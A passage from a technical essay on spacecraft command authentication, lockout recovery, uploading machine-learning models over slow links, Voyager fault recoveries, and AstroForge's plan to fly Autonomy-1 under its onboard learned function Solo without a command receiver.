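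The known-good image can be exempt from the minimum if it only holds a safe attitude, keeps the receiver on, authenticates commands and installs software. Its small size matters because a vulnerability in it could last for the whole mission, as could a wrong value in an unmodifiable safe mode. Attackers may also try to force the satellite to run this image, so the image should not accept any command that the satellite would refuse when running other software.

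Operators can also sign a permit that lets one named satellite return once to one old version, while the general block on old versions stays in place. A satellite that has lost its radio link cannot receive the permit, so permits cannot replace automatic recovery.

### When authentication locks out the owner

Strict authentication rejects an operator with the wrong key just as it rejects an attacker. This can happen if radiation damages the memory that holds the satellite's key, or if a reset returns the satellite to an old key that operators have already destroyed.

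A satellite can reject genuine commands if mission control loses track of the sequence number. Suppose the last number the satellite accepted was 5,000, and it allows steps of up to 100. Mission control's computer fails, and operators restore it from a backup that stopped at 4,600. The satellite will reject their next 400 commands as replays. If they guess and jump to 6,000, it will reject that command too, because the step is larger than 100.

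If telemetry still arrives, it can include the last accepted number, and operators can solve the problem in minutes. Without telemetry, they can send a harmless command repeatedly, numbered 4,700, then 4,800 and so on. The satellite will accept 5,100, because steps of 100 cannot skip over the permitted range. This fails if the spacecraft blocks further attempts after a few rejected commands, a common protection in ground systems.

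Some designers guard against lockout by leaving a way around the protection. Planta and colleagues describe diagnostic backdoors and "clear modes", in which a radio accepts unprotected commands so that a mission can continue. SPARTA instead requires authentication and encryption to stay on even in cyber-safe mode. Under SPARTA, a drop in power also should not put the security functions into an insecure state. These requirements rule out accepting unprotected commands, the easiest way to recover from lockout, so operators have to prepare other methods before launch.

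| Preparation | What it solves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several sets of keys in two separate memories | A damaged or withdrawn key | More secrets to guard, and a record of which set is active |
| Saving the counter every 1,000 commands and resuming at the next thousand after a reset | A counter lost on board | Unused numbers, and a ground system that has to skip ahead too |
| Key label and last accepted number in telemetry | A ground system that has lost count | No help if the transmitter is off |
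| An emergency key, kept offline, for a few recovery commands | Loss of all the normal keys | Secure storage and regular practice for the whole mission |
| A clear mode after weeks without a valid command | Loss of every key | An attacker can open it by jamming the link for long enough |

The emergency key is usually a better choice than the clear mode. It should let operators choose another set of keys, reset the counter and put the spacecraft in safe mode, but not fire thrusters or install software. Operators would regain full authority only after restoring a normal key. A clear mode might still be justified on a cheap satellite without propulsion, because the worst result is often the loss of that satellite. If the satellite has propulsion, an attacker could use it to endanger other objects.

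### Rules on command protection

The binding rules are less detailed than these engineering practices and depend on who operates the spacecraft. NASA's Space System Protection Standard requires the agency's missions to encrypt their commands and at least authenticate any backup command link, although missions can ask for exceptions. The standard does not bind private operators. Space Policy Directive-5 of 2020 recommends that the wider US space industry protect command links with authentication or encryption, but companies are not required to follow either the directive, which sets out principles, or SPARTA, which is technical guidance.

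The European Union's NIS2 Directive requires many organisations to manage cybersecurity risks, including through policies on cryptography. Its space category covers operators of ground infrastructure that supports space services. The directive does not specify how a satellite must check a command, so an operator could comply without signed updates or automatic rollback.

The EU Space Act, which would set common rules for satellites, was still a proposal in late November 2026. The European Commission sent it to the other institutions on 26 June 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026). The original text contained a separate cybersecurity regime for space. The member states' compromise text of March 2026 instead moved the sector towards the EU's existing cybersecurity rules, according to E+H's *EU Space Act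 vs NIS2*.

The European Parliament's industry committee took a similar position on 19 November 2026. WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026) reports that the committee approved its version of the EU Space Act by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, and proposed to integrate space activities into NIS2. The committee also backed opening negotiations with the member states, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years*. In May, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026), member states still disagreed about the Act's scope and its treatment of satellites with both civil and military uses. Until the institutions agree on and adopt a text, the Act creates no duty to authenticate commands or updates.

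### Sending a 20-megabyte model

A secure update is of little use if it takes too long to arrive. A model of 20 megabytes contains 160 million bits. Over a link that carries 1,000 bits per second, sending it takes:

$$\frac{20 \times 10^{6} \times 8}{1{,}000} = 160{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 44 \text{ hours}$$

The upload requires 44 hours of contact time. With five ten-minute contacts a day, as EO-1 had, it would take 53 days, even if no block were lost and operators sent nothing else. At the 4 bits per second of Viking 1's command link, it would take 463 days of continuous transmission.

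Operators therefore need a way to stop a bad model without replacing it. A 100-byte command to switch the model off takes less than a second to send at 1,000 bits per second. The command must be able to interrupt an upload.

Splitting the file into blocks lets the upload continue over many contacts. Each block has its own hash, and the satellite reports which blocks are missing or damaged. A block of 20 kilobytes takes 160 seconds to send, so a ten-minute contact fits three and leaves two minutes unused. Blocks of 2 kilobytes waste less of each contact, but the file then needs ten thousand hashes, which at 32 bytes each add 1.6 per cent to the upload.

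Sending fewer bits saves much more time. Engineers can store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size and slightly changes the network's outputs. For later updates, they can send only what has changed. Ordinary retraining changes almost every weight a little, so a list of differences may be nearly as large as the model. If engineers retrain only the last few layers, the rest stay identical and don't need to be sent again.

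A low-rank update can adjust a whole layer with few numbers. Instead of a new table of weights $W'$, engineers send two narrow tables, $A$ and $B$, whose product is the change:

$$W' = W + AB$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. If $A$ has eight columns and $B$ has eight rows, together they contain 16,000 numbers, or 1.6 per cent as many. An update this small works when the network needs only a simple correction, for example after a camera's colours have shifted slightly, but it may not be enough to teach the network a new task.

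| What operators send | Size | Contact time | Days with five ten-minute contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, 32-bit weights | 20 MB | 44 hours | 53 |
| Whole model, 8-bit weights | 5 MB | 11 hours | 13 |
| Last layers only, 5 per cent of the 32-bit weights | 1 MB | 2.2 hours | 2.7 |
| Low-rank update, 1.6 per cent | 0.32 MB | 43 minutes | 0.9 |

A partial update is safe only if the satellite has exactly the base model that the engineers used. If radiation has flipped a bit in one of the old weights, even an update received without errors produces a network that nobody has tested. The signed manifest should therefore contain hashes of both the base model and the updated model. The satellite checks the base model against its hash before applying the update, and checks the updated model before allowing a trial. If the base model is damaged, operators can resend the damaged block.

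The second check can fail just because two processors round the product $AB$ differently in the last digit, which is harmless. Engineers can avoid this by defining the calculation in whole numbers, which every processor adds and multiplies in the same way. After a partial update, the finished model has to go through the same stored inputs and shadow trial as a complete replacement, because changing 1.6 per cent of the numbers can alter every output.

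## Slow and scarce contact on the Voyagers and AstroForge's Autonomy-1

NASA's two Voyager probes receive commands at 16 bits per second, so sending them the 20-megabyte model from the example above would take almost four months. They launched in 1977 and carry no machine learning. In late November 2026 Voyager 1 was about 25.9 billion kilometres from Earth, and a radio signal took 24 hours to reach it. Voyager 2 was nearly 22 billion kilometres away, with a one-way delay of about 20 hours. Engineers have still used this link to recover both probes from serious faults since 2023.

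AstroForge, an American company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to fly a spacecraft called Autonomy-1 without such help. It would receive no commands after leaving its rocket, and a learned function called Solo would make decisions on board.

### Voyager 2's antenna

On 21 July 2023, operators sent Voyager 2 planned commands that accidentally turned its antenna 2 degrees away from Earth. Data stopped arriving, and the probe could no longer receive commands sent at the usual strength.

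A dish of diameter $D$ concentrates radio waves of wavelength $\lambda$ into a beam with a width of roughly:

$$\theta \approx 70^\circ \times \frac{\lambda}{D}$$

Voyager 2's dish is 3.7 metres across. It receives at a wavelength of about 14 centimetres and sends data at about 3.6, so its receiving beam is 2.7 degrees wide and its transmitting beam only 0.7. A pointing error of 2 degrees put the Earth far outside the transmitting beam. It also cut the strength of incoming signals to somewhat less than a quarter, but a more powerful transmitter on Earth could make up for that loss.

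On 1 August, NASA's Deep Space Network, which has large antennas in California, Spain and Australia, detected Voyager 2's carrier signal. The signal contained no readable data, but it showed that the probe was still working. The next day, the station near Canberra used its most powerful transmitter to send a command to turn the probe's antenna back toward Earth. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the first data came back on 4 August, 37 hours after the transmission.

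Voyager 2 would probably have recovered without the command. Several times a year, a stored program resets its orientation so that the antenna faces the Earth, and the next reset was due on 15 October. Sending the command saved about ten weeks of data. The reset could work because it did not depend on the mistaken commands, unlike the backup program on Viking 1, which used the antenna instructions that operators had probably overwritten.

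### Voyager 1's memory

On 14 November 2023, Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data and began repeating a pattern of ones and zeros. It could still receive commands. Engineers traced the problem to the flight data subsystem, the computer that packages measurements for transmission, but restarting it did not help.

On 1 March 2024 they sent a command that made this computer try other parts of its program, in case doing so could bypass a damaged section. The reply arrived two days later in an unfamiliar format. A Deep Space Network engineer decoded it and found a copy of the computer's entire memory. The team compared this with an older copy, found that about 3 per cent of the memory was corrupted, and attributed the corruption to a single failed chip. Some of the lost memory had held program code.

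The engineers had to put this code elsewhere, but no free space was large enough for all of it, so they divided it into pieces and corrected every reference from one piece to another. For example, suppose a routine of 100 words started at address 5,000, and they moved its second half to address 6,200. An instruction that jumped to address 5,080 would now have to jump to 6,230, and the first half would need a new jump at its end to reach the second.

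They began with the code for engineering data and sent the change on 18 April. Two days later they could check the probe's health for the first time in five months. Two instruments were returning usable data in May, and all four in June.

A stored response could not easily have made this repair, because nobody had prepared for the loss of that chip. The engineers needed the old memory copy, decades-old documents and a working receiver. A modern spacecraft could survive the same failure by switching to a spare computer, provided the spare worked and did not have the same fault.

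### Sending commands at ten bits per second

When a signal is weak, a spacecraft can still understand it if each bit lasts longer, because the receiver then collects more energy per bit. The highest usable rate is approximately:

$$R_{\max} = \frac{P_r}{E_{\text{bit}}}, \qquad P_r \propto \frac{1}{d^2}$$

Here $P_r$ is the received power, $E_{\text{bit}}$ is the energy the receiver needs to distinguish a one from a zero, and $d$ is the distance. At ten times the distance, the power falls to a hundredth, so a link that carried 1,000 bits per second carries 10.

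At that rate, a command of 256 bytes takes:

$$\frac{256 \times 8}{10} = 204.8 \text{ s}$$

Headers and error correction can add more than a minute to a transmission. The few minutes needed to send it hardly matter for Voyager 1, because the signal takes 24 hours to arrive. For a spacecraft 20 million kilometres away, sending the transmission takes longer than the signal's 67-second travel time.

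A tumbling spacecraft may not be able to receive signals for that long. Suppose it turns at 5 degrees per second and its antenna covers 60 degrees. It can receive signals from Earth for 12 seconds in each rotation, enough for 15 bytes at 10 bits per second. Emergency commands should therefore be very short, such as a 4-byte instruction to start a stored recovery sequence. Adding a 16-byte authentication tag would make the command take 16 seconds, which is too long. With an 8-byte tag, it takes 9.6 seconds and fits, not counting other overhead. An attacker limited to the same rate would still need trillions of years to guess the tag.

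AstroForge applied similar reasoning to messages from its second spacecraft, DeepSpace-2. In *Flight Software at AstroForge*, chief executive Matt Gialich describes a 12-byte health message that covers power switches, heaters and the state of the radio. In an emergency, the spacecraft slows its transmission to 400 bits per second, and the message with its error protection takes 1.2 seconds to send. A 256-kilobyte photograph would take over 35 minutes even at the normal rate of 1,000 bits per second.

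### Delay and scarcity

Signal delay is only part of the time operators need to correct a fault. On Voyager 1, the five months between the failure and the first health report were long enough for about 84 round trips of 45 hours each. Engineers spent most of that time working out what to ask the spacecraft and how to repair the code.

| Limit | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Two days for a reply from Voyager 1 | Nothing, though onboard responses can avoid the wait |
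| Antennas | Only one antenna can command Voyager 2 | More large antennas, or a better radio on the spacecraft |
| Power | AstroForge's first spacecraft could run for about 2.5 hours on its battery | A larger battery or earlier load shedding |
| Staff | Lewis went unattended for 12 hours | More operators, or automatic monitoring on the ground |

Voyager 2 can receive commands from only one antenna, a 70-metre dish near Canberra. The spacecraft is too far south for the stations in California and Spain, and the smaller dishes at Canberra cannot transmit strongly enough. NASA closed the 70-metre antenna to commands for most of the period from March 2020 to February 2021, and planned another long closure from May 2025 to February 2026. If Voyager 2 were mispointed during such a closure, it would have to rely on its scheduled reset.

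Gialich, in *The Next Frontier of Deep Space*, considers autonomy essentially a requirement in deep space because real-time communication is virtually impossible. This is true for a landing. At 20 million kilometres from Earth, a signal's round trip takes just over two minutes, so if DeepSpace-2 descends towards an asteroid at 10 centimetres per second, it moves about 13 metres before a reply can arrive. Most faults during a long cruise allow more time than that, and the round trip is much shorter than the wait for an antenna. For those faults, automatic monitoring on the ground could replace some operators while keeping the ability to send commands.

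### How AstroForge lost Odin

AstroForge's first deep-space craft, Odin, launched on 26 February 2025 on the same rocket as Lunar Trailblazer. Snowden writes in *Odin't* that the company built it in less than ten months for about $3.5 million and gave it a 30 per cent chance of success. Odin's transmitter amplifier was off by default. Its battery could last about 2.5 hours if the solar panels did not open, and tests before shipment had shown a possible problem with opening them.

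*Ground Communications* (Gialich, 2025) describes how the ground stations failed. For the first four hours, AstroForge had only one station, a 5-metre dish in Australia, and wrong settings prevented contact for at least the first 45 minutes. In the Azores, a transmitter amplifier had burned out less than a day before launch, and the spares were already in use. A new mobile phone mast next to one of the dishes in India caused too much interference for AstroForge to rely on the dish. A station in Kentucky could receive but had no licence to transmit to Odin, and it turned out to need another amplifier to pick up weak signals.

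A German amateur radio group heard Odin about seven hours after launch. Gialich says in *Earning the Learnings* that the signal lasted 13 seconds and the team needed hours to confirm its origin. On battery alone, Odin would have run out of power before the group heard it, so the panels must have produced some. Amateur radio operators and another station detected a second signal later that day, but the amateurs' recording was corrupted. When AstroForge finally got time on a 32-metre dish in India, a test signal that the staff could not switch off drowned out everything else for eight hours.

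Snowden counts two-way communication among the mission's achievements but reports that the team saw no sign that Odin received its later commands. The leading theory is that the solar panels did not open fully and lock. Another is that the spacecraft was tumbling, so its antenna pointed at Earth only briefly. *Hope is all but lost for private asteroid probe in deep space* reported that Odin was still on its planned path, about 435,000 kilometres away.

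Controllers could not help Odin because the ground antennas were misconfigured, broken or booked by others. Delay played almost no part, since a signal took a second or less to reach Odin during the first day.

Better autonomy might have kept Odin working, for example by turning it to get more sunlight on a partly opened panel. But most of the documented ground failures affected reception on the ground, either alone or along with transmission. A spacecraft that receives no commands would still need working ground antennas to collect its results. AstroForge's first lesson, to have the next spacecraft start transmitting a beacon automatically, would have helped without removing the receiver.

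### What AstroForge plans for Solo

Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reports AstroForge's claim that Autonomy-1 will be the first mission to finish its work after separation without any command from the ground. The claim depends on a narrow definition of a mission, because Sputnik 1 had no command receiver in 1957, although it did little except transmit. NASA's DART could not receive commands either, but it collided with its target before finishing its mission.

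Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA, sans aucune commande* reports that Autonomy-1 is due to fly on the first launch of Stoke Space's Nova rocket and to operate COMPASS, a NASA instrument for studying the Sun. According to the article, Solo works above AstroForge's deterministic flight software, which follows rules and physical models that engineers wrote. Solo monitors nearly 2,500 sensors for anomalies and decides what the spacecraft should do next. If the deterministic software can refuse these decisions, Solo does not have final control of the spacecraft.

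False alarms could be a serious problem with this many sensors. If each channel produced only one false alarm in ten years, Solo would still receive about 250 a year. On an ordinary mission, operators could raise a threshold or ignore a failed sensor. On Autonomy-1, Solo or the deterministic software would have to do this, and either could start ignoring a warning that mattered.

The company reportedly intended to leave out the command receiver but said that this might change. Operators could keep a promise to send no commands by leaving a working receiver unused, but removing the receiver would make the promise impossible to break.

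DeepSpace-2 was supposed to test Solo first, running it in shadow mode while engineers controlled the spacecraft. Clubic expected the test to begin at the end of 2026, when DeepSpace-2 was due to fly with Intuitive Machines' IM-3 lunar mission. Astrospace.it's *La missione IM* puts that launch in 2027, so there is no shadow-mode result from DeepSpace-2 yet. Because of the delay and the nine months DeepSpace-2 needs to reach its asteroid, AstroForge may launch Autonomy-1 before it has seen how Solo would have handled the approach and landing.

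### AstroForge's case for giving up commands

AstroForge has good reasons to depend less on the ground. According to Gialich, NASA's network already has more requests than it can serve, and access is difficult and expensive for a private company without NASA's sponsorship. For Odin, AstroForge dealt with five companies to use ten antennas in six countries. A spacecraft that needs no commands doesn't require strong ground transmitters or permission to use them, and it can send its data to any available receiving antenna.

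Staff may cost even more. NASA's OSIRIS-REx, which brought back a sample from the asteroid Bennu, needed about a hundred operators working in shifts, according to Clubic. If each operator cost $200,000 a year, the team would cost $20 million a year. Gialich expects future AstroForge missions to cost less than $10 million each, including launch, so the company couldn't give every spacecraft a team of that size.

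Some faults also develop faster than any ground team can respond. Hitomi broke apart roughly half an hour after its thrusters took over. An operator would have needed to be in contact, understand the fault and send the right command within that time.

A spacecraft without a receiver is also safe from forged commands, and a lost key can't lock out its owner. Operators can't harm it by sending a mistaken command either, as happened when they turned Voyager 2's antenna away from Earth and when they uploaded a wrong thruster table to Hitomi. Omitting the receiver doesn't protect against malicious or faulty software installed before launch, and nobody could remove that software afterwards.

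These are all arguments for doing routine work without commands. Only the last, about forged and mistaken commands, requires removing the receiver. A company can dismiss most of its operators and still keep an emergency command.

### What a spacecraft loses without a receiver

Engineers can no longer correct a mistake in the software, switch off the learned function or replace its weights. DeepSpace-2's design relies on such corrections. Gialich writes that if the spacecraft uses more power than it collects, it has to keep its computers and radios running so that operators can diagnose the problem and send a command to fix it. Autonomy-1 would have to survive without operators to fall back on.

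A command-loss timer would also make no sense on a spacecraft without a receiver, because silence from the ground would be normal. Voyager 2 still works because its timer switched it to the backup receiver when the main one failed in 1978. A spacecraft without a receiver needs no spare receiver, but it cannot tell whether anyone hears its transmitter. It could switch between two transmitters every week, so that if one failed, the ground would still receive its signal half the time. With a receiver, it could recover the other half through a single command to stay on the working transmitter.

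One-way transmission makes lost data harder to replace. DeepSpace-2 splits files into pieces, and the ground can ask for any that are missing. If 5 per cent of the pieces fail to arrive, a file of 1,000 pieces takes about 1,053 transmissions, including repeats. Without requests, sending every piece twice takes 2,000 transmissions and still leaves two or three pieces missing on average. Codes that spread the information over extra pieces are more efficient than sending everything twice, but the spacecraft has to choose the amount of extra data before it knows how many pieces will be lost.

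Without a receiver on the spacecraft, the ground also loses two-way ranging, which measures distance by timing a signal that a station sends and the spacecraft returns. Stations then have to rely on the spacecraft's own signal, its reported position or telescopes. Large dishes need good predictions of where to point. At 300,000 kilometres, a beam 0.3 degrees wide loses half the signal's strength if its centre misses the spacecraft by about 785 kilometres.

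Regulators may object as well. The international Radio Regulations require space stations to have a device that can stop their transmissions by remote command when the rules require it. US licensing rules have also accepted other methods, such as a timer or a limited battery life. A timer can end transmissions after the mission, but it cannot respond to an unexpected complaint about interference.

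### Which faults each design could survive

The comparison below assumes that both spacecraft have the same conventional fault protection and that the one with a receiver can reach a ground station before it runs out of power.

| Fault | With a command receiver | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Antenna points away from the Earth | A strong command or a scheduled reset | A scheduled reset |
| Failed memory chip holds essential code | Engineers can move the code | A spare computer or another stored copy |
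| Wrong panel direction stored before launch | Operators can correct and save it | The software has to discover the error itself |
| Solar panel fails to lock | Stored retries, then new ideas from engineers | Stored retries and any response Solo can find |
| Battery drains within minutes | Automatic load shedding | Automatic load shedding |
| Solo makes poor choices within its limits | Operators can switch it off | A conventional monitor or timer has to switch it off |
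| Someone sends a harmful command | Authentication, limits and rollback | The command has no effect |

Engineers can let a spacecraft handle some faults that the ground would otherwise have to fix by writing software that checks its assumptions. Lunar Trailblazer's panels faced away from the Sun because of a sign error. Simple code could have turned them to several angles, measured the current at each and kept the angle that produced the most. This requires no learned function, and it would work after a reset even if the reset erased the earlier result.

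It does require someone to anticipate that the stored direction might be wrong. Voyager 1's repair would have been harder to prepare because it depended on which part of the program was lost. Solo might combine known actions in a useful new way, but the fault may also disable Solo if it runs on the damaged computer.

DeepSpace-2's hardware would give Autonomy-1 a reasonable starting point. Two radiation-hardened microcontrollers manage power, heat and the radios. They can restart the more powerful flight computers or switch to a spare, so a crashed learned function would not by itself stop the radio. In minimum-power mode, the spacecraft turns the flight computers off and runs only the functions it needs to survive.

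Safe mode is less independent. Gialich describes a flight computer that uses wheels, gyroscopes, star trackers and Sun sensors to face the Sun. If Solo ran on the same computer, one software or radiation fault could disable both Solo and the Sun-pointing control. Many devices also stay on as long as either microcontroller requests power for them. This prevents one failed microcontroller from turning off essential equipment, but it could also let one keep draining the battery. For a spacecraft that nobody can command, a simple Sun-pointing controller outside the flight computers and a voltage cut-off that neither microcontroller can override would be worth the extra hardware.

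### Evidence that would justify removing the receiver

The shadow-mode test on DeepSpace-2 could show whether Solo recognises faults and how often it proposes needless actions. Agreement with the operators would be weak evidence on its own, since most decisions on a healthy spacecraft are routine. As with AFRL's monitors, the test cannot show how the spacecraft would have responded to Solo's decisions.

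The operators' own commands would be more informative. AstroForge could record every command that corrected a fault on DeepSpace-2 and assess whether the spacecraft would have survived without it. Engineers could then recreate each case on a ground copy, with Solo in control and no help allowed. A separate team should add faults unknown to Solo's developers, including wrong constants, missing code and false sensor readings.

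AstroForge would need about 28 spacecraft-years without a rescue to be 95 per cent confident that a one-year mission has at least a 90 per cent chance of not needing one. This assumes that rescues occur independently and at a constant rate. Ten inexpensive spacecraft could supply this evidence in about three years, which suits the company's plan to fly often and learn from failures. But spacecraft with the same software share its faults. If a design error appeared after six months, operators would need a command link to correct it on all ten; otherwise, they might lose the whole group.

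Saving money could justify accepting a higher risk. Suppose a spacecraft without a command link costs $10 million and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, so each success costs $16.7 million on average. If a command link raises the success rate to 90 per cent, it is worth adding if it costs less than $5 million per spacecraft. These success rates are assumed, and AstroForge has published none that could replace them. The calculation also leaves out harm to other spacecraft and the loss of an instrument like COMPASS, which may be harder to replace than its spacecraft.

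AstroForge could start gathering this evidence on Autonomy-1 without giving up the receiver. It would publish the conditions under which operators may intervene before launch, and send commands only if one of them occurred. The receiver would accept only a few authenticated commands, such as switching Solo off, entering safe mode or restoring a known-good image. If the spacecraft finished its work without any commands, the company would have demonstrated the same autonomy as it would have without a receiver. If the spacecraft needed help, the demonstration would fail, but engineers might save COMPASS and find out what Solo had missed.
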